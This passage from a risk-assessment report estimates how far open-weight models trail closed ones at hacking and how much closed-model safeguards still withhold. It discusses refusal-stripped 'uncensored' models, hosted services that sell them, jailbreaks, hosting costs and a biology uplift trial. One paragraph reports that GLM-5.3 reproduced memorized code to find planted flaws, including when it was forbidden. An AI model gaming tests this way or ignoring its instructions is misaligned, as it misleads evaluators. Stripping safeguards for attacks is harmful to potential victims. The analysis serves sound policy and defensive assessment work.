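The single completion shows that Kimi K3 can attack a small, weakly defended company network from start to finish without human help, once someone gives it access and a goal. One success in ten attempts is poor evidence of how often it can do this, because that result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The test also leaves out conditions the model would face outside the laboratory, such as consequences for setting off alarms, and its designers deliberately included a workable attack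 route.

In each of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, the model earns credit for milestones towards a working attack, the last of which is running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 reached 32% of all milestones but never the last one. From that score alone, an assessor would conclude that it was some distance behind the leaders, but an attacker who needed a finished exploit would get nothing from it on these tasks. A skilled group might still complete an attack that the model had partly built.

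These results are hard to convert into a lag in months. Kimi K3 got further on the simulated network than GLM-5.2, which had matched Opus 4.5, so it trailed closed models on that test by at most about eight months if its weights came out on schedule. The joint assessment is explicitly preliminary, and its overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability has an especially wide margin of error because it relies on ExploitBench alone.

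### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, a month after Kimi K3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). With the two-week delay for safety work, the weights would be released around 28 August.

Kumari reports that in Anthropic's ExploitBench runs, which counted only complete attacks, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 56 of 410 attempts, compared with 50 for GLM-5.3. A difference of six is well within chance. The uncertainty is also larger than it would be for 410 independent attempts, because the runs covered only 41 flaws, presumably with ten tries at each, and a model that fails on a flaw once will often fail on it again. The result supports the claim that the two models are close on this test, but it doesn't show which is better.

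Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, so the lag on this test is between four and five months. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI similarly found GLM-5.3 to be about four months behind the leading US systems, and the most capable open model for cybersecurity so far. Fasano and colleagues date that assessment to 17 September. CAISI's similar estimate matters because, unlike Anthropic, CAISI does not sell a competing model.

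UK AISI warned in July that its results could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought in April. Judging by ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 has now repeated at least part of that jump. In another Anthropic test, it took full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 did so in none. With so few successes, the difference could be due to chance. If two equally good models had four successes between them, one of them would have all four about one time in eight.

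Epoch estimates a longer lag. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry reports that GLM-5.3 scored about as well on Epoch's index of hacking ability as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. Whether this agrees with CAISI's estimate depends on the date the lag is counted from, so assessors should check that date. If it is counted from the release of the weights, GLM-5.3 matches the closed models of February 2026, when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out. It would then still be behind the April models, and Epoch would disagree with CAISI. If the lag is counted from mid-October, when Epoch published the estimate, GLM-5.3 matches the closed models of March or April, and the two estimates roughly agree.

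Z.ai's own figures, which nobody has verified independently, suggest that the lag depends heavily on the kind of task. The journalists Baptista and Chen report that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find flaws in code and confirm that they are real. Mythos 5, a closed model that Anthropic announced in June 2026, scored 83.8%. On this test the lag would be less than three months. But on ExploitBench GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% against 78.0% for Mythos 5, and in a timed test it completed 130 attack-building tasks in six hours, while Mythos 5 completed 181 in two. GLM-5.3 seems to find flaws about as well as Mythos 5 but to be much slower at turning them into attacks.

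Results from different ExploitBench reports are not comparable. Mythos Preview reached 57% of the milestones in CAISI's test but completed attacks in only 14% of attempts in Anthropic's. In the joint test of Kimi K3, the leading closed models took full control in 49% of tasks, which may reflect newer models, a different set-up or both. GLM-5.3's 12% in Anthropic's test is roughly level with Mythos Preview's result there, but only about a quarter of the leading models' 49% in the joint test.

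### Remembered code

Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill at finding software flaws may come from memory. The security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. Code that the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the firm examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). In some runs the remembered code gave an early clue, and in others it supported something the model had already found. In a separate test, the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had forbidden it.

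A model that has memorized a program's original code can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions. This does not help it find flaws that were already in the original, which are what attackers usually look for. High scores on planted flaws may therefore exaggerate what a model can do against real software. Irregular saw closed models use memorized code too, so it is unclear whether correcting for this would lengthen or shorten the lag.

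Memorization explains less of GLM-5.3's success against recent software. Anthropic's researchers used the model to find several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. According to a summary in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 also turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes, for roughly $1,000 each. Experts directed this work, so it shows what a skilled group could do with the model rather than a novice.

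These cases suggest a limit to how much any lag matters. If an open model can already break into the kind of target a criminal group chooses, a closed model four months ahead mainly adds speed and reliability.

### The newest closed models

Closed models kept improving after GLM-5.3 came out. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, less than a week after GLM-5.3's weights appeared, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of that month. Irregular has tested all three on multi-stage attacks based on real incidents. The attacks require a model to choose a route, coordinate steps that depend on each other and recover from failures.

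GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10, and Gemini 4 Argon 12 of 12, according to *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid. The scenario sets were not identical, so the percentages (23, 90 and 100) are only roughly comparable, but the sets would have to differ greatly in difficulty to explain a gap this large.

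Open models are also advancing on this test. In August, Kimi K3 became the first of them to complete a single scenario, and GLM-5.3 completed three about two months later. Irregular had seen closed models make similar progress, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, more than eight months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. The lag on long attacks could therefore be as much as eight months, which is longer than on ExploitBench and fits the pattern UK AISI found for GLM-5.2.

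The lag measured when an open model is released soon goes out of date, because it grows every day afterwards. If GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of late April, it was four months behind when its weights came out and six months behind by the end of October. The next open release shortens the lag only if it is better at hacking than GLM-5.3, and Moonshot's filtering of Kimi K3.1 Pro makes this less certain than it once was. Anyone assessing a claim about a particular closed model should compare that model with the best open one on the day of the assessment, and again after each major open release.

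### Safeguards off, and no special tuning

Both government institutes tried to measure what models can do, whether or not they would normally refuse. In CAISI's capability tests and the joint test of Kimi K3, the US closed models ran without the external safeguards that are on for customers. The scores therefore show the most that a closed model's safeguards could withhold, which is the right figure to compare with the fallback.

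CAISI tested all the models only with their refusal training in place. Refusals probably lowered the open models' scores very little in these tests. UK AISI easily got past V4-Pro's occasional refusals, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's tasks. Stripping out GLM-5.3's refusals seems to lower its hacking scores by a few percent at most, so its published results describe the stripped model fairly well.

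The institutes gave the open models no special help. UK AISI did not look for the instructions, tools or extra training that would bring out their best performance, so it thinks its results slightly underestimate them. An attacker with the weights can also fine-tune a model for one kind of target, which customers of a closed service usually cannot do to the same extent. A mid-tier group with a good engineer might therefore face a somewhat shorter lag than the published one.

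Epoch says its general estimate may instead understate the gap, because open models do worse on private benchmarks and leading companies do not always release their best models. The second reason matters less to an assessor, because an attacker cannot use an unreleased model.

### Biology and chemistry

UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking results, and the lag does vary by field. Epoch found open models about seven months behind in visual and spatial reasoning, which it tested with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. CAISI measured a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 in hacking than overall, but Epoch's estimate for hacking is longer than its general estimate.

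None of these evaluations of GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 provides an adequate comparison for biological or chemical weapons. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the US models did. But CAISI graded compliance and detail, not accuracy.

The science tests come closer to measuring knowledge. GLM-5.2 trailed the three closed models by 5 to 9 points on FrontierScience and was level with one of them on GPQA. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance. This suggests that open models know about as much textbook science as closed ones, but both tests mix biology and chemistry with physics, and neither measures whether a model can plan laboratory work or explain why an experiment has failed. Such results could be misleading, because in hacking the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched on short tasks were newer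 than those it matched on a long attack.

OpenAI's tests of a specially trained gpt-oss compared open and closed models in biology, but they date from 2025, and the open models of late 2026 are much stronger. An assessor who has no newer comparison should treat the lag in biology as unknown rather than assume it matches the four-month lag in hacking. A useful comparison would give the same test to an open model and the closed model, both with their safeguards removed, and have specialists grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

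## Running or obtaining a model without refusals

Someone who has removed the refusals from GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3 still needs machines that can run it. A month of regular use can cost more than the removal did for models this large. An attacker who can't pay for that has to use a smaller model or find someone else who runs a large one.

### Why Kimi K3 doesn't fit on a home computer

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in fast memory. The memory it needs is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Dugan (2026), in *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*, does this sum for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters at 4 bits, or half a byte, each:

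2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

The files are slightly larger, at 1.56 terabytes according to the chip maker AMD (2026), because they store some weights more precisely. A top gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights would take 49 of them. AMD's MI355X, an accelerator (a processor built for AI work in data centres), has 288 gigabytes, so it would take six.

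Kimi K3 uses only a small part of its weights for each token. Most of the weights belong to 896 sections called experts, and each token passes through 16 of them in each layer that has them. This reduces the arithmetic but not the memory required, because the next token may use different experts.

A patient owner could keep the experts on a disk and read them in as needed. The experts take up 1,446 gigabytes by AMD's figures, so generating each token would mean reading about 26 gigabytes. A fast home drive reads around 7 gigabytes a second, so each token would take nearly 4 seconds and a 750-word answer about an hour. An attack that required 10,000 such answers would take more than a year.

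| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Hardware that can hold them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small stripped model | 8 billion | 4 GB at half a byte each | Laptop |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 35 GB at half a byte each | Powerful workstation or one data-centre card |
| GLM-5.3 | About 700 billion | 700 GB at one byte each | Eight H200 cards (1,128 GB) |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | Eight cards of 288 GB (2,304 GB) |

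Six of the largest cards could hold Kimi K3 and one user's working data, but Dugan treats eight as the minimum because the software splits a model most easily across two, four or eight cards and hosting companies rent cards singly or in eights. AMD has loaded the model on eight of its own cards and checked its answers on school mathematics problems, but gives no speed figures.

### Renting enough hardware

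In July 2026, a machine with eight suitable AMD cards cost about $38 an hour or $27,800 a month from DigitalOcean, the cloud company that published Dugan's article. Comparable Nvidia hardware cost more by the end of November. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* cites an index price of $7.19 an hour for the B300, which also has 288 gigabytes of memory. Eight would cost about $58 an hour, or $42,000 for a full month.

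EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $10.85 an hour for the same card in the same week, or $87 an hour for eight. The two figures may cover different sellers or contract lengths. An assessor should use the whole range and not assume that hardware gets cheaper with time. On the index that The Business Times cites, the B300's price has risen 58% from $4.55 an hour a year earlier.

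A mid-tier group would not need the machine around the clock. Running Kimi K3 for 160 hours, a working month for one person, would cost between $9,000 and $14,000. GLM-5.3, the stronger of the two at hacking, is cheaper because it fits on eight H200s. Tom's Hardware priced one H200 at $3.79 an hour, and EconoTimes put it at $6.88 in late November, so 160 hours on eight of them would cost between $5,000 and $9,000. The group can afford this if it expects to earn anything from the attack. Most novices can't afford it, or wouldn't risk that much on a plan they may never finish.

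### Paying by the token instead

Developers of open models also sell access to them, at far lower prices than those for closed models. UK AISI used the developers' advertised prices to compare the cost of one 100-million-token attempt at its simulated company network. It also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Model | 100-million-token run | Comparison on solved tasks |
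|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | About $85 | $15.17 per task |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 per task, on the tasks it shared with Opus 4.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | About $85 | $12.50 per task |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 per task, on the tasks it shared with Opus 4.5 |

For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times. The extra attempts help most when the model fails partly by chance, and help little if it stalls at the same step of an attack each time because it lacks the skill.

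These prices don't measure the cost of running a private copy. UK AISI used other hosting companies for the open models and warns that real costs may vary. A service also spreads the cost of each machine over many customers, whereas a group that rents its own machine also pays for its idle time.

By Dugan's figures for Kimi K3, a heavy user who gets through 50 million tokens a month would pay at most $750 through a service, against $27,800 to rent a dedicated machine, or 37 times as much. The machine breaks even only if it produces about 1.8 billion tokens a month, or around 700 every second, day and night. DigitalOcean sells both kinds of access, so it has no obvious reason to favour one.

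A private run of GLM-5.2 would therefore cost more than $46. If it took ten hours on eight H200s, it would cost $300 to $550, although several runs could share the machine. Even at ten times the advertised price, a group would spend far less on computing than on the people who plan the attack.

Cheap hosting services normally run the original model, and the companies that run them can watch for abuse and close accounts. An attacker who needs a model with its refusals removed has to host it themselves or find a company willing to host it.

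### Ready-made copies

Few people need to remove refusals themselves, because others publish models with the refusals already removed. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 ablated models in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a story by the US broadcaster NPR carried by WXXI News.

Other counts differ because they include different things. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) found 11,598 stripped models under a broader definition than NPR's. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) identifies 3,471 original stripped models published on the site between January 2024 and early March 2026, plus 8,164 compressed copies of such models. 10a Labs used a language model to classify them, without human checks, and counted entries on the site rather than distinct sets of weights. The growth is still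 hard to doubt, since the monthly number of new originals in 10a Labs' count rose from about 89 before an automated removal tool appeared in late 2025 to about 338 afterwards.

Compressed copies of stripped models matter more to a novice than the originals because compression lets a model run on ordinary hardware. They also make stripped models hard to withdraw. Other people had made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, and deleting the originals would leave those copies in place.

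Downloads suggest wide interest but are a poor measure of how many people are involved. The creator of one removal tool told the Financial Times, according to The Irish Times, that people had downloaded models made with it 13 million times. Nobody has verified this figure, and one person or an automated system can download the same model repeatedly.

The totals are hard to interpret without knowing how large the models are. 10a Labs found that 41% of them had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, the sizes that run most easily on laptops and home graphics cards. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI safety company Alice, told NPR that anyone with a $400 laptop can now run a removal tool at home. That may be true for a small model, but a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory could hold less than a fortieth of GLM-5.3's weights.

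A small model with its safeguards removed also contains less knowledge than a large one, as FAR.AI's biology test showed. The lags given in the previous section are for very large models and do not apply to a model that runs on a laptop.

A novice who downloads an "uncensored" model at random may still meet refusals. 10a Labs cites a 2025 study by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, well below the rate Tech Against Terrorism measured for its two models stripped of safeguards.

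Ease of use seems to affect what people build more than the number of models does. 10a Labs found 1,643 published applications that use or recommend stripped models. About 30 new ones appeared each month in mid-2024, and 140 to 188 each month by late 2025. The rise began before the surge in new stripped models, when it was becoming possible to install one with a single command. In 110 of the applications, the user can reach the model through a messaging app without handling any weights. 10a Labs classed a quarter of the applications as malicious by design, but published code is not evidence that anyone has used it to do harm.

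### GLM-5.3 without refusals, as a service

In September 2026, a company began selling access to a version of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed. Gizmodo describes the company as a Palo Alto startup, founded in 2025, that advertises AI that "doesn't say no". Customers send requests through a web browser or from their own programs, so they don't need their own accelerators or machine learning skills.

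The company says its purpose is defensive. According to SC Media, it wants to support offensive security work, tests of AI agents and red-teaming, in which defenders attack their own systems to find weaknesses. A co-founder argued that imitating attackers will let defenders move as fast as possible. There is demand for this, as Hugging Face found when closed models blocked its investigation of the July break-in. Some security firms told reporters that such tools help them, while others would rather fine-tune existing models.

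Andrew Yoon, an AI safety expert, compared ablated models to sociopaths and predicted that people would use them to cause harm. SC Media also reports that the company had not yet introduced robust identity checks. It offers a moderation layer, but customers choose the limits. The company says it is working on ways to prevent violence.

Hosted access changes more for novices than another thousand small models would. Anyone who can open an account avoids the difficulty of running the largest open models themselves. Tse and colleagues expected danger mainly from well-resourced actors because of that difficulty. Price is not much of an obstacle either, since 10a Labs describes another company that sells access to a 24-billion-parameter model stripped of its safeguards for $0.20 per million input tokens.

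Someone who uses a hosted model gives up the privacy of running a downloaded one. The hosting company can read requests, keep records, block customers and comply with a court order. The service is similar to a closed model with lax rules, and the company could tighten those rules or shut the service down. A careful criminal group might prefer to pay for its own machine. A novice may not think about records, or may correctly guess that nobody checks them.

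An assessor also shouldn't assume that the service's version performs as well as the one Anthropic tested. The company running the service may have used a different method to remove refusals, or compressed the model to save money.

### Why access isn't enough for a novice

A novice with a capable model that doesn't refuse still has to tell good answers from bad ones. Removing refusals may make this harder, since Fafuła found that ablation made models more optimistic. Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a US counterterrorism centre, told NPR that some ablated models cheerfully praise a plan for a bomb. He worries that this could draw an isolated person further in. It also makes the model a poor adviser, because a beginner most needs to hear what is wrong with the plan.

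The longer an attack is, the more it matters whether the user can correct the model's mistakes. Suppose a model gets each step of a 32-step attack right 95% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ends the attempt. A novice who can't correct any mistakes will finish 0.95³², or 19%, of attempts. A specialist who notices and repairs half of them raises the success rate per step to 97.5% and finishes 44%. Real steps differ in difficulty, and a model can sometimes recover by itself, but the calculation shows why the same model is more useful to a mid-tier group than to a novice. GLM-5.3 failed most of Irregular's multi-stage attacks, so a novice who relies on it to do everything will often be unable to finish an attack.

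Biological and chemical weapons also require physical work. The best evidence on this comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), in which 153 people with little laboratory experience each worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five harmless tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The main measure was how many participants completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

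| Result | With models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models' safety classifiers were off, so the trial comes close to showing what novices could do with closed models that had no external safeguards. Access to the models gave novices no measurable gain on the main outcome. The models often supplied wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Participants who used models placed their first orders for materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

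The trial doesn't show that models are useless to novices. So few people finished that the result is compatible with anything from a reduction in success of about three quarters to a 2.6-fold increase. A trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. People with models also got further on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and finished the cell-growing task about six days earlier. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

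The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants never had to combine the tasks into one project. Half of them also came from biology-related fields, so people without that background might have done worse. But participants could use the models only during sessions, which made the work harder, and 40% of those with model access never uploaded a photograph of their work for advice.

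UK AISI found that models help novices write virus-recovery protocols, which is compatible with these results because a person can write a sound plan and still fail to carry it out. But novices in its internal studies did succeed at hard laboratory tasks, so better models and better use of them may make physical work less of an obstacle.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Open models have since surpassed those models in general ability. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level overall with GPT-5.2, which is newer than any model the participants used. A novice using a hosted GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed may therefore get better advice than the participants did, though nobody has shown this for biology. The trial's low completion rates are weak evidence of what a beginner could do in hacking, because a hacker doesn't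 have to keep cells alive and usually learns within minutes whether a step has worked.

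## Calculating what closed-model safeguards still add

How much a closed model's safeguards take from an attacker depends on what the attacker would do instead. An assessor can put a number on this by fixing one attacker, one task and one deadline, and estimating the attacker's result with each option. Results run from 0 to 100, and the easiest way to read them is as the percentage chance of finishing the task in time. The calculation needs four estimates:

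- C, the result with the closed model if it had no safeguards
- S, the result with the closed model as its developer offers it, including anything the attacker gets through jailbreaks
- O, the result with a stripped open model, allowing for the time and money it takes to obtain and run one
- B, the result without any AI

An attacker who always picks the best option gets the largest of C, O and B if the closed model has no safeguards, and the largest of S, O and B if it has them. Safeguard value is the difference:

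safeguard value = max(C, O, B) − max(S, O, B)

When the unguarded closed model is the attacker's best option, C is the largest number and the formula becomes C − max(S, O, B). Since max(S, O, B) is at least O, safeguard value can't exceed C − O. If a stripped open model would serve the attacker as well as the unguarded closed one, the closed model's safeguards add nothing on that task, even if they block every harmful request.

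### Four illustrative attackers

Nobody has measured these four numbers for a real attacker. The figures in the table are invented to show how the calculation behaves.

| Attacker | C | S | O | B | Value if no open model existed | Value with the open-weight fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-tier group | 60 | 25 | 45 | 20 | 60 − 25 = 35 | 60 − 45 = 15 |
| Novice | 40 | 10 | 15 | 5 | 40 − 10 = 30 | 40 − 15 = 25 |
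| State programme | 90 | 80 | 82 | 78 | 90 − 80 = 10 | 90 − 82 = 8 |
| Novice with easy access to a hosted stripped model | 40 | 10 | 35 | 5 | 40 − 10 = 30 | 40 − 35 = 5 |

The mid-tier group loses 35 points if the closed model is the only AI available, but recovers 20 of them by switching to an open one, so the safeguards' remaining value is 15. For this group, that value changes only if C or O changes, so better filters would not increase it. If the developer cut S from 25 to 5, the group would still use the open model and get 45.

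The novice can't easily run a strong open model, so O is low and the closed model's safeguards keep most of their value. These safeguards need not be any better than those the mid-tier group faces. In the last row, someone else runs the stripped model and sells access to it, which raises O from 15 to 35 and cuts the value from 25 to 5, although neither the closed model nor its safeguards have changed. Of the four results, the novice's is the easiest for someone other than the developer to overturn.

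Safeguards add little against either the state programme (8 points) or the novice with hosted access (5 points), but for different reasons. The state programme gets 78 without any AI, so even perfect safeguards in a world without open models could take only 12 points from it. Against the novice, safeguards add little because the open model is available. Taking it away would restore 25 points of their value against the novice, compared with 2 against the state.

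S could rise from 25 to 45 without helping the mid-tier group, so a developer that looked only at that group might decide to relax its safeguards. But relaxing them would help others, and if the change also raised the first novice's S from 10 to 30, safeguard value against that novice would fall from 25 to 10.

### How far to trust the result

Safeguard value is the difference between two uncertain estimates, so it is less certain than either. Suppose C and O for the mid-tier group each have a standard error of 10 points and the errors are independent. The standard error of the difference is then √(10² + 10²), or about 14 points, so an assessor could hardly tell a safeguard value of 15 from zero. Testing both models on the same tasks with the same people reduces this error, because an unusually hard set of tasks lowers both scores and so has less effect on the difference.

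The number of successes that safeguards prevent also depends on how many attackers there are. If 200 novices and 10 mid-tier groups attempted the task, safeguards would prevent about 50 successes by novices (25% of 200) and 1.5 by groups (15% of 10). If all the novices had easy access to a hosted stripped model, the 50 would fall to 10. These counts don't measure total harm, because one success by a skilled group may do far more damage than one by a novice.

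Harm may not rise in proportion to task results either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports predictions from experts and people with good forecasting records about the laboratory trial in which novices worked with and without AI models. The forecasters predicted that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold benefit from the models, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Laboratory skill is only one of several things an attacker needs, so a safeguard value of 25 points on one step of a plan may mean a much smaller fall in the chance that the whole plan works.

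### A delay of about five months

Attackers can get better results from open models as those models improve. Published estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones at hacking mostly fall between three and eight months, so five months is a reasonable round figure. If a closed model gains some ability on 1 January and an open model matches it on 1 June, safeguards can keep that ability from a well-equipped group for about five months. A jailbreak would shorten the delay. A novice who can't run the largest open models would wait longer, until a smaller model caught up or someone offered a large one as a service.

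By June the developer will probably have released a better closed model, whose safeguards withhold a new set of abilities. The value of safeguards can therefore stay at 15 points month after month, even though each particular ability becomes available after five months. This means that safeguards delay each ability by only five months, but also that they keep attackers five months behind. Which of these matters more depends on how much damage an attacker can do with the older ability.

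UK AISI describes this delay as an "adaptation buffer", an idea that comes from the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, according to the page for her interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Helen Toner*). Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* argues that using such buffers well is more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, estimates that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. It reaches a similar conclusion from this gap, that resilience should be the urgent priority.

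*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) uses "adaptation" for measures that reduce the harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent, and treats them as a complement to controls on the capability itself. Safeguards on a closed model are one such control, and they give society time to adapt. If nobody adapts while they hold, they may have achieved very little by the time an open model catches up.

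### When delay prevents harm

A delay prevents harm if something changes in the meantime to make the later attack fail. In hacking, defenders can fix the flaws an attacker would use. Suppose a new closed model could exploit 1,000 flaws in widely used software, and defenders with access to it fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month. If an open model catches up after five months, about 444 flaws (1,000 × 0.85⁵) are left. If defenders fix only 3% a month, about 859 are left.

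Anthropic tried to use the time in this way when, in April 2026, it gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Their progress was now limited by how fast people could verify, report and fix flaws, rather than how fast they could find them.

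In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier noted that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic had withheld the details outsiders would need to check its account. He also denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right about that, the closed model's C is lower than Anthropic suggests and its safeguards withhold less. Mythos Preview did carry out attacks much better than older models in the government tests described earlier, but that is a different skill from finding flaws.

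The update came about a month after the project began, so the low repair rate may still rise. But finding a flaw or publishing a fix doesn't protect users until they install the fix. GLM-5.3 turned fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received them. An assessor who wants to know whether a delay is preventing harm should therefore count the machines that have received the fixes rather than the flaws that defenders have found.

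UK AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders who have access to the most capable closed systems. A hospital or small company without that access benefits only through its software suppliers, and only if it installs their updates.

### When it only postpones harm

How often the attacker strikes also matters. A ransomware crew attacks repeatedly, so five months with a weaker model means fewer successful attacks, and the crew can't make up the difference later. If a crew makes one attempt a month and the safeguard value stays at 15 points, the delay prevents 5 × 0.15, or 0.75, successful attacks per crew. If the open model improves steadily, so that the value falls from 15 points to zero over the five months, the delay prevents about half as many.

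A group planning a single attack can wait, so safeguards merely delay the attack unless the target changes or the group gives up or gets caught. Biological attacks come closest to this case, because people don't become immune to a virus the way software receives a fix. Governments would have to use the delay for other defenses, such as vaccines, disease surveillance, or checks on who orders synthetic DNA. In Lawfare, a law and national security publication, a researcher who had led tests for dangerous abilities at OpenAI asked whether the world was ready for such abilities to become commonplace, perhaps without any safety measures.

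Some experts think preparation could make a large difference. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their median estimates were as follows.

| Scenario | Risk in the year |
|---|---|
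| Baseline | 0.3% |
| AI lets half of non-experts synthesise influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with a package of protective measures | 0.4% |

The package removes 0.85 of the 0.95 points that AI adds, or about nine tenths. This fall can't all be credited to safeguards on closed models, because they were only part of the package. It required leading models to have closed weights, which removes the open-weight fallback, and protection against jailbreaks, which lowers S in the formula. It also required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders, which makes the task harder with every option. The survey doesn't show how much of the fall would remain if open models of the same ability were available.

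The experts' other answers are a reason not to rely heavily on these figures. Most did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

### Small gaps on threshold tasks

On some harmful tasks, every small improvement in the model increases the harm. A scammer who uses a slightly worse model to write messages probably gets slightly fewer victims, so the value of safeguards on this task is about as large as the gap between the closed and open models. Other tasks have a threshold. An exploit either gives the attacker control of a machine or it doesn't, so a model just short of the required ability may achieve nothing.

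In UK AISI's simulated company network, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached step 7 of 32 with slightly fewer tokens, on average, than any other model tested, but stalled after step 11. Closed models' safeguards would therefore have added nothing against an attacker whose goal lay at step 7, since GLM-5.2 would have served just as well. They would have kept their full value if the attacker relied on the model to complete all 32 steps, which GLM-5.2 did not do.

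A long chain of steps can have much the same effect even if no single step is hard. Suppose an unguarded closed model gets each step right 98% of the time, an open model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one mistake ends the attempt.

| Steps in the attack | Closed model finishes | Open model finishes | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 95% | 3 |
| 10 | 82% | 60% | 22 |
| 32 | 52% | 19% | 33 |
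| 100 | 13% | 0.6% | 13 |

A 3-point gap in success rate per step becomes a 33-point gap over 32 steps. At 100 steps the gap is smaller in points because even the closed model usually fails, but the closed model is 22 times as likely to finish.

Repeated attempts reduce this advantage. With ten independent tries at the 32-step attack, the open model succeeds at least once 88% of the time and the closed model almost always, so the gap falls from 33 percentage points to 12. Retrying works only if the model fails by chance and a failed attempt doesn't alert the target.

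A skilled person can also do steps the model can't. If a specialist in a mid-tier group completes step 12 by hand, the model may be able to continue from there, and the threshold no longer protects anyone. A novice can't do this, so on threshold tasks, closed-model safeguards keep the most value against people without skill in the field.

Each new open model slightly reduces the protection that closed-model safeguards add on gradual tasks, but on a threshold task a single release may remove all of it, even if the model's average test score has risen by only a few points. An assessor should identify the step at which open models fail and retest it after every major release.

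### Attackers who don't choose perfectly

The formula assumes that attackers know which option is best and take it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examine this assumption in a closely related case, where a developer weakens its safeguards after a competitor offers an equally capable model with weaker ones. They name three conditions for this to add no misuse risk: attackers must know about the riskier model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

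Safeguard value is higher when some attackers don't know about the stripped open model, because they may try the best-known model, get refused, and never learn that a less famous one would have helped. Suppose only 60% of mid-tier groups know about the stripped model and the rest use the guarded closed one. Their average result is 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 25 = 37, so safeguard value is 60 − 37 = 23 instead of 15. The effect is larger for novices with access to a hosted stripped model. If only 30% of them know about the service, their average result is 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 10 = 17.5, and safeguard value is 22.5 instead of 5. The upper limit of C − O therefore holds only for attackers who choose the most helpful model available to them, and news coverage of a service that doesn't refuse can reduce safeguard value without any technical change.

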